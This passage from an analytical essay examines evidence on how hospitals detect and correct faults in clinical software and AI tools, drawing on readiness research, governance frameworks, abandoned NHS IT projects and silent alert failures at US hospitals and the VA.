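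Other studies also give Prediction 5 some support. *Sustainable Implementation of Physician-Pharmacist Collaborative Clinics for Diabetes Management* rated 29 constructs at three units and found that five strongly distinguished between the units, including communications, learning climate and leadership engagement. *Providing "a beam of light to see the gaps"*, a study of HIV care in Kenya, could not distinguish high performers from low ones in its own sample, but it reports that an earlier evaluation of the same improvement method found communications and available resources strongly associated with performance. The evidence on resources is less consistent. *Implementation of simulation modelling to improve service planning* compared three sites, and all three were short of resources, including the two that did well.

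Communication has the most consistent record as a predictor of a programme's success, but interviews held afterwards cannot show which came first. Staff may talk to each other more because a programme is going well.

### Readiness measures

Readiness should be easier to test, because it comes before the change and researchers can measure it with a questionnaire. But Weiner called outcomes perhaps the "least theorized and least studied" aspect of readiness. *The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores* summarises an earlier review by Weiner and others, which found only four studies on whether readiness measures predict how organisations perform. Three came from business, and all four measured readiness and outcomes at the same time, which is a weakness because staff who have just seen a change succeed will probably remember having been ready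 for it.

The evidence that readiness scores predict later results has improved less than one might expect. Mettert, Dorsey and colleagues (2017), in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research*, noted that few measures in the field had established predictive validity, meaning that scores taken now agree with results observed later. Miake-Lye, Delevan and colleagues (2020), in *Unpacking organizational readiness for change*, found it still unclear how best to measure readiness in different settings. According to Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational readiness for change*, the evidence on whether readiness matters for implementation, and under what conditions, "remains ambiguous". A hospital that scores well on a readiness survey before buying a patient deterioration score has therefore learned something about how its staff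 feel, but perhaps little about whether the adoption will succeed.

### Frameworks for governing AI

Research on AI in health care has mostly added new frameworks and has seldom used the old ones, let alone tested them. *From Algorithm to Policy* (Sabri and Alabdali, 2026) cites a review in which fewer than 5% of 1,200 publications on AI in health care applied an established framework. Its own bibliometric study, which maps a field by counting and sorting its publications, covered 3,780 articles on AI governance and implementation in health care and found relatively few on organisational readiness. These findings show that researchers have neglected readiness, but cannot show that it would have helped. Sabri and Alabdali also say that they inferred the gaps in the field instead of measuring them.

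*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 frameworks for governing AI in hospitals, only six of which came out of primary studies. On a seven-point scale, 14 scored three or lower for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored three or lower for implementability, which covers matters such as feasibility and resource needs. Sixteen of the 19 include maintenance and monitoring, but most of the people who developed them were reading one another's recommendations, so their agreement is not independent.

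A maturity model ranks organisations by how developed their practices are. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) sorts the recommendations of 29 articles into seven domains and derives five levels from them. A hospital's overall level is that of its weakest domain. To reach level 3, it needs a named governance body with the right to make decisions, documented local validation that includes checks on patient subgroups, and live monitoring with a route for reporting incidents. A hospital without monitoring stays at level 2, even if it meets every other requirement.

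The weakest-link rule suits the oversight loop, in which one missed step can leave a fault in place. But the levels depend mostly on whether the parts exist, and an existing part can still be slow. The invented hospital Northgate might well qualify for level 3 if it had validated the score on its own patients, but its committee left a faulty score running for weeks. Millbrook waited for nurses to complain, which matches the model's description of level 1 monitoring, yet it suspended the score the same afternoon they did. In the model, staff, expertise and independence from the supplier also increase together across the levels, so a hospital's level could not show which of them mattered.

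No one has tested Hussein and colleagues' levels, Alami and colleagues' model or Sabri and Alabdali's proposed framework by comparing hospitals' scores with the AI failures those hospitals later catch or miss. Hussein and colleagues concede that there is little evidence governance frameworks work, and they call for randomised trials.

### Why hindsight flatters a framework

Studies of failure often lack a comparison group. Suppose 80 of 100 hospital software projects are complex and 20 are simple, and that 32 of the complex projects and 8 of the simple ones fail. Both kinds fail 40% of the time, so complexity makes no difference. A researcher who examines only the 40 failures will find that 80% were complex, and may blame complexity. Careful interviews with people from the failed projects won't reveal the mistake. She would also have to look at the successful projects, of which 80% (48 of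 60) were complex too.

Damschroder and Lowery did include successes, but they drew their sites from the top and bottom quarters of participation. This sampling helps to find candidate explanations but is a poor way to judge their strength, because a factor that separates the best sites from the worst may explain very little about the many in between.

Their study also shows what can happen when researchers treat use as a measure of success. In the first year, one site enrolled 26.7 of every 1,000 eligible veterans, which put it in the top quarter nationally. One of the sites they eventually rated as successful enrolled 19.2. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that staff at the first site did an initial assessment and then referred veterans to a community programme without following them up, so they reclassified the site as a low implementer. Researchers who study AI oversight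 could make the same mistake if they measure it by counting dashboards or committee meetings.

### Diagnosis, not prophecy

Defenders can fairly reply that the frameworks were never meant for forecasting. Greenhalgh and colleagues warn against applying NASSS as a formula and recommend it for designing technologies and planning projects. *Implementation science in nutrition practice* similarly describes CFIR as a tool that a team can use before launch to anticipate barriers and afterwards to explain results. A framework can help one hospital by prompting questions, even if it does not predict outcomes across hundreds. CFIR would have been useful at Northgate, for example, if it had led somebody to ask who could suspend the score between committee meetings.

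This is a good defence of the frameworks as checklists, but planning also involves forecasts. A hospital that can afford either an analyst or a better reporting system, but not both, has to guess which will help more. CFIR cannot help it choose because, as *Using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research to Identify Barriers and Facilitators* points out, it gives every construct equal weight. Greenhalgh and colleagues also suggest using NASSS to spot technologies that have little chance of lasting, large-scale adoption, which is a forecast too. Nor does the defence support the six predictions about which organisations are more likely to catch and correct faults. For now, those predictions are reasonable guesses. The fifth has some indirect support, and the third, on the power to stop a system, has almost none from this literature.

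### A study that would test them

A proper test would recruit hospitals, score each one on the six factors and write down the predictions before their systems go live. Scoring organisations first and measuring outcomes later is feasible. *Exploring organizational readiness* surveyed nurses from 37 Swedish child health centres as a digital obesity programme began, then, 19 weeks later, counted the families who had gained access to it. *Associations between organizational readiness and implementation fidelity* tracked use of a digital record for labour care at three, six and nine months. Both measured use of the new tool, so a study of oversight would need a different outcome.

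That outcome is hard to measure because a fault that everyone misses leaves no record. Independent auditors would have to go through each system's logs, date the start of every fault they found, and note when the hospital detected it, found the cause, decided what to do, corrected it and checked the repair. Those dates would show which step of the loop failed. A faulty update that a supplier sends to all its customers on the same night would be especially informative, since every hospital would face the same problem.

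The study would also have to be large. Suppose that hospitals with a named owner fully correct 40% of faults within a month, and hospitals without one correct 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, with one fault per hospital, researchers would need about 80 hospitals in each group. That is 40 times as many per group as in the MOVE! comparison, and the study would test only one prediction. The number is not unrealistic, since *Development of a comprehensive measure of organizational readiness* planned to survey two separate samples of 100 health centre sites.

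Because hospitals' advantages usually occur together, researchers would need to recruit small hospitals with experience of running models and large ones without it. Following several systems in each hospital would help to separate the effects of a system's complexity from those of the hospital's competence, and following the same product under different contracts would help to isolate the effect of dependence on the supplier. Researchers could assign two of the factors at random, by giving some hospitals a named owner with power to suspend the system and others a staffed reporting channel, but they could not randomise experience.

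The predictions should also be more accurate than predictions based on a simple measure, such as the number of beds. If bed count predicted the results just as well, the six factors would add no predictive value beyond hospital size. Hospitals that know auditors are checking their logs are likely to check them too, which would distort the results. Auditing some hospitals only at the end, from stored logs, would show how much of the hospitals' checking was due to being watched.

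## What do abandoned health IT projects show?

Nobody has yet run a forward-looking study of oversight, so the best available test of the six predictions is to look at past cases. Health services have abandoned many IT projects, and researchers, auditors and journalists have recorded how some ended. Their accounts are relevant mainly to predictions 3, 4 and 6, which concern the power to stop a system, its complexity, and dependence on its supplier.

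### Desertion and withdrawal

"Abandonment" can mean withdrawal or desertion. In withdrawal, the organisation finds a fault and takes the system out of use, so oversight has worked at least up to the third step of the loop. In desertion, users reject the system by stopping using it or never starting, but nobody with authority acts on their judgement. A deserted system can also be mistaken for a safeguard. For example, a deterioration score that staff don't use keeps calculating, and the hospital may still list it among its safety measures.

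Both kinds occurred in the six British programmes that led to the NASSS framework. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2018) reports their outcomes after up to three years.

| Technology | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Video consultations, diabetes in pregnancy | The clinic gave them up |
| Video consultations, heart failure | On hold after fewer than 20 consultations |
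| Video consultations, adult diabetes and cancer surgery | Kept, for about 20% of consultations |
| GPS trackers for people with cognitive impairment who wander | 7 people agreed to try one; 3 still used it |
| Pendant alarms | Kept, in widespread use |
| Home monitoring for heart failure | Patchy use within a clinical trial |
| Web portal for organising a relative's care | Very few families used it |
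| Phone app for the same purpose | About 7,500 registered users |
| Shared data warehouse with a model predicting hospital admissions | Kept, though it frustrated staff |

The web portal is a clear example of an abandoned project. Its developer sold it to care organisations and did not at first expect them or the families to need training or support. Greenhalgh and colleagues identified fewer than five families actively using it.

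The pregnancy clinic's case was closer to a withdrawal. Diabetes in pregnancy can change quickly and harm the fetus, and the lead physician, who felt accountable to the unborn child, offered video appointments to only 3% of patients before the service dropped them. The clinicians had judged that video did not suit these patients. Nobody had found a defect in the software, Skype, which the adult diabetes clinic kept using.

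### HealthSpace

HealthSpace was an online personal health record that the English National Health Service (NHS) introduced in 2007. With a basic account, patients could type in their own readings, such as blood pressure. An advanced account also let them see a summary of their medical record and, later, exchange messages with their doctor. *Adoption, non-adoption, and abandonment of a personal electronic health record* (Greenhalgh, Hinder and colleagues, 2010) reports an evaluation of HealthSpace for the Department of Health, based on 160 staff interviews and 3,000 pages of documents.

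The planners assumed in 2007 that well over 5% of people over 16 would use advanced accounts, and in 2008 they raised the figure to about 10%. By October 2010 the NHS had sent letters inviting 2,442,215 people to open one. Of these, 11,953 downloaded the form, 3,933 took it to an office for processing, and 2,913 activated an account, or about one in 840 of those invited. The official risk assessment covered the risk of having too few staff to process applications, but not the risk that patients might not be interested.

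At monthly meetings with Connecting for Health, the national agency in charge, the local project leads repeatedly complained about low uptake and pointed out that a system nobody used could not produce the promised savings. They could report problems but could not change the product or close it. The Department, which could do both, turned down a £98 million extension as too risky, then approved a smaller version, at about £18 million, for a year from January 2010. When the evaluation came out that November, the Department called it "a historical snapshot" and said that development would continue, according to Digital Health's *Greenhalgh attacks HealthSpace response* (2010).

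By August 2011 only 25 patients a month were using an advanced HealthSpace account to look at their records. Digital Health's *In the summary time* (2012) puts the cost in January of that year at £6,000 for each advanced user. The Department announced in May 2012 that HealthSpace would close, almost three years after the trade press reported that only 812 people had activated an advanced account.

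Even then, the official explanation was probably incomplete. Digital Health's *Final death knell for HealthSpace* (2012) reported that Charles Gutteridge, the Department's national clinical director for informatics, said it was "too difficult to make an account" and too difficult to log on. Applicants did have to show three proofs of identity in person and then wait for a code from a national office. But fewer than one in 200 of the people invited downloaded the form. If all of them had completed the process, uptake would still have been 0.49%, about a tenth of the lowest forecast. The paperwork may still have deterred some people who heard about it and never downloaded the form.

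In their evaluation, Greenhalgh and colleagues watched 21 people try a basic account. All of them were disappointed to find an empty record that they had to fill in themselves, and none entered any health data. The researchers therefore doubted that easier registration would rescue the service. Finding the cause, the second step of the oversight loop, matters because an organisation that misdiagnoses a failure can repeat it in the replacement. By June 2012 the NHS was already planning another website for patients to see their records.

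### The National Programme for IT

HealthSpace was a small part of the National Programme for IT, which the government launched in 2002 to give the NHS in England shared electronic records. The Department of Health bought record systems centrally from a few large suppliers, who were to install them in hospitals across whole regions.

Delay was the most obvious fault. By 2008, auditors expected full deployment of the care records systems to take until 2014–15, four years longer than planned, though the National Audit Office still judged the original vision feasible in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS*. In January 2009, the chairman of the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee said that essential systems were late or, once installed, did not meet clinical staff's expectations. In September 2011, the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. Spending had reached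 £6.4 billion by March of that year, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011).

Some doctors say they foresaw the programme's failure much earlier. Paul Cundy, who chaired a joint IT committee of two doctors' organisations, told Digital Health in 2012 that GPs had soon realised the plans would not happen and had waited for the programme to fall apart. It already had by then, so he may be overstating how much they foresaw. If he is right, the people best placed to report the fault saw no point in doing more than wait.

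Hospitals could refuse the new systems, but UK Parliament's *IT in the NHS report* (2009) warned that taxpayers might still have to pay suppliers for them. The Department, which had signed the contracts, also found them hard to leave. In 2011, an official told MPs that ending the contract with one supplier, CSC, could cost more than the contract's £1.3 billion value (Doyle, *Embattled NHS Chief Tries To Defend IT Programme*).

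The decision to dismantle the programme therefore did not immediately end it. Two years later, the committee found that all the component programmes were continuing and that the Department was still honouring the existing contracts. According to the committee's report, quoted in National Health Executive's *NPfIT among worst contracting fiascos in history and costs still rising*, the only change the Department could point to was new governance arrangements. The estimated cost had reached £9.8 billion. WiredGov's *Review of the final benefits statement* records that about £2.5 billion of this was due to be incurred after March 2012, when the decision to dismantle had already been made.

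### Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles suspended its system, Patient Care Expert, much sooner. Doctors used it to enter prescriptions and test orders on a computer instead of on paper, and it could warn them about dangerous drug interactions. The hospital introduced the system in October 2002 and suspended it about three months later, in January 2003.

The doctors who used the system noticed the trouble first. They complained that it endangered patients and created too much work, according to Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003). Logging in, entering an order and logging out could take five minutes or more, eWeek reported. In a news report preserved in DocNotes' *Cedars Sinai Medical Center suspends CPOE* (2003), one cardiologist wanted the hospital to "put it on hold until it can be made better". Management decided to suspend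 the system under heavy pressure from the doctors.

Cedars-Sinai's managers had reasons to persist with the project. It had cost millions of dollars, and a California law required hospitals to carry out plans by 2005 to reduce medication errors, including through new technology. But stopping was easier in one respect than it was for the English Department of Health, because Cedars-Sinai, unlike most American hospitals, had developed its own software and had no outside developer to pay off.

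This is the clearest withdrawal of the three, but the hospital did not complete the oversight loop. It investigated the cause after switching the system off, and by September 2004 it was describing problems with clinical and administrative workflows at a conference, according to eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004). An official said the hospital would not restart the system before 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*.

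The press reports also don't make clear how much of the doctors' anger was about safety and how much was about time. A slow system takes up doctors' time on every order, so they have a strong motive to complain about it whether or not it harms patients. A fast system that occasionally dropped an order might have lasted much longer.

### Power, complexity and suppliers

These cases only partly support prediction 3, about a named owner with the power to stop the system. HealthSpace's owner had the power to close it but kept it open for years after local staff reported the problem. No account of Cedars-Sinai identifies a single owner, yet the hospital acted within months.

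A better explanation may be how much pressure dissatisfied users could put on whoever held the power. Cedars-Sinai could not treat patients without its doctors. HealthSpace's patients could only stop using it, which caused the Department no immediate problem. A dispute over the Summary Care Record, the national record that HealthSpace displayed, also fits this explanation. In December 2010 the NHS suspended the creation of these records in London after the committees representing the city's GPs demanded a halt. The GPs objected to creating records without patients' consent, and they had leverage because the records came from their own files. Three episodes cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that prediction 3 should take into account whether the owner has to listen to users, as well as whether there is an owner.

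Prediction 4, on complexity, is harder to test. The NASSS programmes cannot provide independent evidence for it, because Greenhalgh and colleagues used them to build the framework. Greenhalgh and Abimbola (2019), in *The NASSS Framework*, present the link between complexity and failure as a hypothesis for others to test.

The National Programme fits prediction 4, since it was vast and very slow to stop. The other two cases count against the prediction. HealthSpace's basic account was little more than an online form, while the Cedars-Sinai system handled drugs, laboratory tests and safety warnings throughout a large hospital, yet the Cedars-Sinai system came out of use far sooner. In the video clinics, too, staff were most cautious where the illness was least predictable. These cases support the objection that complex and dangerous systems attract more scrutiny. Complexity may be a greater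 obstacle to repairing a system than to stopping it, since Cedars-Sinai took three months to stop its system but could not relaunch it in the next two years.

The evidence fits prediction 6, on dependence, better. Supplier contracts kept the National Programme's costs running after it officially ended, while Cedars-Sinai could switch off its own software. Smaller examples also support the prediction. Staff might have fixed the faults in some of the pendant alarms, but tampering with the alarms risked voiding the warranty. An automatic update stopped Skype from working on clinic computers until someone with administrator rights approved it, so some clinics had to use the telephone.

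Even so, ownership may matter less than access to somebody who can change the software. In the heart failure trial, the research nurse worked alongside the technical team, so they could fix small problems as they arose. The data warehouse came from an outside company whose developers kept updating its interface at the buyer's request. By contrast, the state controlled HealthSpace, but the local NHS organisations that ran its registration offices depended on a distant agency as much as they would have on a company.

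### Faults that nobody can see

A serious objection to drawing lessons about oversight from abandoned projects is that they tend to fail visibly. HealthSpace's monthly account figures showed its failure, the National Programme missed published deadlines, and doctors at Cedars-Sinai could see how long their typing took. A deterioration score that has stopped receiving lactate results can still be heavily used, on time and fast, so none of these signs would expose the fault. Nobody needed post-deployment monitoring to notice the famous failures, so we can learn very little from them about the first step of the loop.

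These projects are more informative about the later steps. The Department took years to close HealthSpace, a service that almost nobody used. A hospital would not necessarily be even slower to act on a fault that only an analyst could see, because closing HealthSpace meant admitting that a national policy had failed, while correcting a laboratory code embarrasses nobody. The comparison is fairer for faults so serious that the hospital would have to switch the system off and explain why it had bought it.

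The surviving records are also unrepresentative. When a hospital quickly and quietly turns off a bad alert, there is nothing for auditors to investigate or newspapers to report. The well-documented cases are therefore probably slower and more expensive than the typical one, though the size of the difference is unknown.

Two of the programmes did have less visible faults. Few people used HealthSpace's messaging function, and most of those the researchers interviewed liked it. But some saw it as a safety measure for emergencies, although their doctors had apparently told them not to use it that way. One patient planned to email a GP who worked only two days a week. The practices had set up no formal system for handling messages. The researchers found the danger by asking patients how they used the service, which the number of accounts would not have shown.

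Of these cases, the data warehouse is the most like a hospital's AI. Its model scored patients' risk of hospital admission so that health and social care teams could step in early. Staff learned that the scores gave an incomplete picture, and used their own judgement to add patients the model had not flagged. Greenhalgh and colleagues concluded that the technology was "not truly fit for purpose" but survived because it met policy expectations. Adding patients by hand probably protected some of them, but it did not fix the model, so a high-risk patient whom the model missed and no clinician knew would still have gone unnoticed.

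In a more recent Australian study of decision support in everyday use, *Applying the Non-Adoption, Abandonment, Scale-up, Spread, and Sustainability Framework Across Implementation Stages*, Fernando, Abell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 staff of a five-hospital service between 2021 and 2023. They cite misuse and eventual abandonment as known risks of such software, but they did not follow any tool to its end. They describe neglect after launch. Of the 126 helpful, hindering and neutral factors they identified in the interviews, 61% concerned the period before installation, and they found few cycles of monitoring and revision. These findings depend partly on what the interviewers asked. Staff also described unclear governance, and the service had not maintained its clinical champions once the tools were in use.

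The organisation's informatics staff were skilled, and many had worked together for more than ten years. Both should have helped, according to predictions 1 and 2. Yet when asked about keeping an AI tool accurate over time, one senior manager thought nobody had quite worked out how to do it. A clinician recalled that the record system once had a function for gradually reducing a patient's dose of a drug, but one day it disappeared. Someone may have removed it deliberately and for good reason, but the clinician never learned what had happened.

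## What do electronic record rollouts show about faults that go unnoticed?

Hospital systems that fail unnoticed while staff keep using them are a closer precedent than HealthSpace for an unmonitored AI system. The best-documented examples come from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces four faults in the alerts of a record system that the hospital had built itself. The alerts were if-then rules with no machine learning, so checking whether they worked should have been easier than it would be for a risk score.

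### Four faults at the Brigham

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often disturbs the thyroid. At the Brigham, an alert reminded doctors when patients on the drug were due for a yearly thyroid test. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for code 40.

The alerts stopped gradually. Patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired in their first year on the drug anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as old patients came off the drug and new ones started it. Adam Wright discovered the fault by luck in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the record system and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. By then the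 fault had gone undetected for more than three years, and the hospital corrected it the next day.

Wright's team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. One alert, which reminded doctors to order a blood lead test for two-year-olds, stood out immediately because it had stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011. The cause was much harder to find. The change log that engineers kept by hand showed no edits to the alert's rule since 2006. A software fault had scrambled the order of edits in the automatic log, so the team had to restore old backup tapes.

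The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on the patient's gender and smoking status, without specifying which answers should count. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so the alert could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer opened the wrong rule by mistake. Somebody later corrected the fault by removing the conditions, again without recording the change, and the hospital's managers did not learn that there had been a fault.

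The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade included code cleanup that was not supposed to change how reminders worked. Over a weekend, reminders of all kinds multiplied, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with suggestions for mammograms and Pap smears. In the other, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes failed after a server restart and stopped identifying any drug as an antiplatelet (a drug, such as aspirin, that helps prevent clots). An alert then advised doctors to prescribe antiplatelets to every patient with coronary artery disease, including those who already took them.

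| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | On a graph, after it had ended |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Many users complained |
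| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | Outside drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users complained |

Wright and colleagues estimated these figures by fitting a straight-line trend to the days when each alert worked, adjusting for weekends, and comparing the actual count with the trend. The same alert can fire many times for one patient, so far fewer patients than alerts were involved. The researchers are inconsistent about how the last two faults were discovered. In their methods section they credit a review of the firing data, but in their case reports they describe users complaining almost at once.

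### Why nobody reports a missing alert

Both faults that suppressed alerts lasted for more than two years, while both faults that produced false ones ended within three weeks. Scale may explain part of the difference, since the antiplatelet fault added about 3,700 alerts a day, whereas the lead fault removed about 208 and the amiodarone fault about eight. But 208 false lead alerts a day would be unlikely to go unreported for 850 days.

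A doctor can recognise a false alert from what is on the screen, for example when it recommends aspirin and the medication list already includes it. To notice a missing alert, the doctor has to know that the alert exists, that this patient qualifies for it and that it should have appeared by now. Doctors who remember all that hardly need the alert, so those who depend on it most are the least likely to notice that it has stopped appearing.

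A later set of nine faults, from several health systems, suggests that small numbers of false alerts also get noticed. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that recommended blood monitoring for patients on cyclosporine, a transplant drug, even if they used it only as eye drops. Doctors who overrode the alert typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", which led to a correction. Users' comments exposed two more of the false alerts.

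One of the missing alerts in that series should have prompted doctors to offer smokers help with quitting. It failed for smokers who used a new nasal spray for dry eyes, because the spray contained a drug that also helps people stop smoking, and the software classed them as already in treatment. A researcher happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check.

Hospitals other than the Brigham had such faults too. For their 2016 paper, Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen decision support malfunction, 19 of them at least once a year. Eighteen blamed upgrades to the record system, 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields, and ten blamed an upgrade to another clinical system. Twelve had seen somebody switch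 a rule on or off by accident, and seven cited a corrupted database or another system's failure. None was totally confident that their hospital could prevent or catch every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

The sample was small and self-selected, so it cannot show how common malfunctions are nationally. Twenty-four of the officers had learned of malfunctions from users, compared with nine from continuing tests and six from performance reports. These counts do not strongly support relying on users, because the officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about, and a hospital that relies on complaints will hear mostly about faults that people can see.

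### Searching for what is not there

Somebody has to look for what is missing to find faults that go unnoticed. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) did this with five years of firing data for 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University, which used a record system from Epic, a large American supplier. They judged that 21 alerts had suspicious patterns and confirmed four malfunctions, none of which analysts or users had noticed.

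The causes were ordinary. Staff switched off an influenza vaccine reminder at the end of each season, and in two later years they forgot to switch it back on. A cancer clinic had an alert for missing height measurements, which doctors need to calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped when the hospital retired the clinic's entry in the scheduling system. An alert about a blood thinner mostly stopped after routine maintenance of the drug list. The fourth alert, for heart disease, began to fire twice as often after an edit that should have made it fire less often, and nobody could explain why.

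Kassakian and colleagues calculate that a hospital with more than 200 alerts should expect one or two malfunctions a year. The true rate could be higher, because they could not determine what had happened in nine of the 21 suspicious cases. Automatic statistical checks flagged 62 alerts. The expert reviewer considered only 18 of these suspicious, and three of those were confirmed malfunctions. A hospital that adopts such checks therefore needs someone with time to investigate many false alarms, which is the spare capacity in prediction 1.

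A hospital can also test the software with a case whose right answer is already known, as happened by accident in Wright's demonstration. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals on safety, runs a test in which hospital staff enter invented patients and dangerous prescriptions into their own record system and note which prescriptions produce a warning. David Classen and colleagues published the results for 2,314 hospitals in 2020. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Scores on basic checks, such as allergies, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%, and scores on advanced checks, such as whether a drug suits the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results, rose from 29.6% to 46.1%.

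After a decade of improvement, hospitals' systems still gave no warning for a third of the hazards in the test. Some of the missing warnings may be ones that a hospital decided against or never set up, so the figure doesn't measure how often the systems malfunction. Hospitals also chose whether to take part and could prepare for the test. The test is especially useful for oversight because it reveals missing warnings, at least on the day of the test, without anyone having to notice them during ordinary work.

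### One product in two children's hospitals

Some harm does not show up in any single alert or order. In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced an order-entry system throughout the hospital in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, expected to find that it had saved lives. They examined 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the launch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

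Staff had several reasons to be unhappy with the software. According to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), they could not order drugs for a child who had not yet arrived, because the child was not in the system. There were no usable order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for common situations), so doctors had to enter each order separately. A nurse then had to activate the order and the pharmacy had to process it before the drug became available. Doctors and nurses also spent more time away from the bedside.

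People on the ward could see these delays, but they could hardly have noticed the rise in the death rate, which only a count of deaths before and after the launch revealed. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, so there were about 21 more deaths than expected over five months, or about four a month among very sick children.

Seattle's children's hospital later installed the same product in its intensive care unit, with a different result. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found that mortality fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before the launch to 3.46% in the 13 months after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Leaders of the two hospitals had reviewed Pittsburgh's problems together before Seattle went live. According to the US health research agency's summary of the study, Seattle prepared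 standard order sets, let staff obtain emergency drugs without going through the computer and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face.

Neither study can prove that careful preparation made the difference, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effects from those of other things that changed at the same time, such as the season, the staff and the illnesses going round. Pittsburgh's five months ran from October to March, but Han and colleagues also compared matching five-month periods and still found higher mortality with the new system, which makes the season a less likely explanation. They accepted that their design could not establish cause and effect.

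The studies also covered different patients: Pittsburgh's included only transferred children, while Seattle's included everyone in intensive care, of whom just 284 were transfers. Mortality among the Seattle transfers fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which works out to only about 20 deaths in all. That is too few to detect a modest change, though a rise as steep as Pittsburgh's would probably have shown.

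In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven experts reviewed the two studies and called them "almost non-comparable". They also thought that the results of such projects often depend more on the organisation than on the technology. A Dutch comparison listed in OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019) is consistent with this. Order entry failed at a university medical centre but succeeded at a non-academic hospital, although one would expect the reverse if size and expertise were enough for success.

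Pittsburgh's result is also rare. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* reviews 54 studies, of which 23 found significantly lower mortality with electronic records, 29 found no significant change and only two found higher mortality. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* summarises a study of 17 hospitals that replaced one record system with another. That study had a stronger design because it compared changes in those hospitals with changes elsewhere, and it found no effect on deaths within 30 days. Electronic records do not usually kill patients, but Pittsburgh could not have learned how its own children were doing from an average over many hospitals.

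Prediction 2 concerns earlier experience. Seattle learned from another hospital's difficulties with the same product, which a small deployer could also do if earlier adopters were willing to talk.

### Orders in a queue that nobody watched

The largest documented silent failure in a new record system occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, went live in October 2020 with software from Cerner, which also supplied Pittsburgh and which Oracle bought in 2022. To order a scan or an appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a list. If the doctor picked a location that the software could not match to the order, the system accepted the order, displayed it as successful and sent it to an "unknown queue", which the hospital's staff did not know about and could not see. The VA's old system would have refused the order.

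By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022). The VA's own reviewers made 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm, classing two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless patient at risk of suicide never reached the clinic. The patient later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and went into hospital. In a case classed as minor, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment.

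The hospital detected this fault quickly. Four days after the launch, patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled, and a radiology technician reported the missing orders. The next day the supplier's service desk found more than 2,000 of them. Alerts had also gone missing at the Brigham, but doctors don't wait for alerts the way patients wait for a scan they have been told to expect. Because detection depended partly on patients asking about their scans, those least able to chase an appointment had the least protection.

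Correcting the fault took far longer. In June 2021 a VA leader suggested removing the unmatched locations from the list, and Cerner finished removing them in September, nearly 11 months after the first report. Doctors received a warning in February 2022. Until March 2022 the VA could not produce its own list of the stranded orders, so a Cerner employee had to send one every day. Hospital staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

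The last step of the oversight loop, checking the correction, also failed. At a meeting in June 2022, the head of the VA's records programme said the work was complete and the queue held an average of 28 orders, but inspectors had found 522 in it that morning.

The VA's deputy secretary disputed much of this account. He blamed data entry mistakes for most unfilled orders and objected to including radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total. The second objection has some merit, since radiology staff with the right access could find their orders in another part of the system. The inspectors replied that someone still had to deal with every one. Another 2,512 orders were for other services, including the one for the psychiatric appointment.

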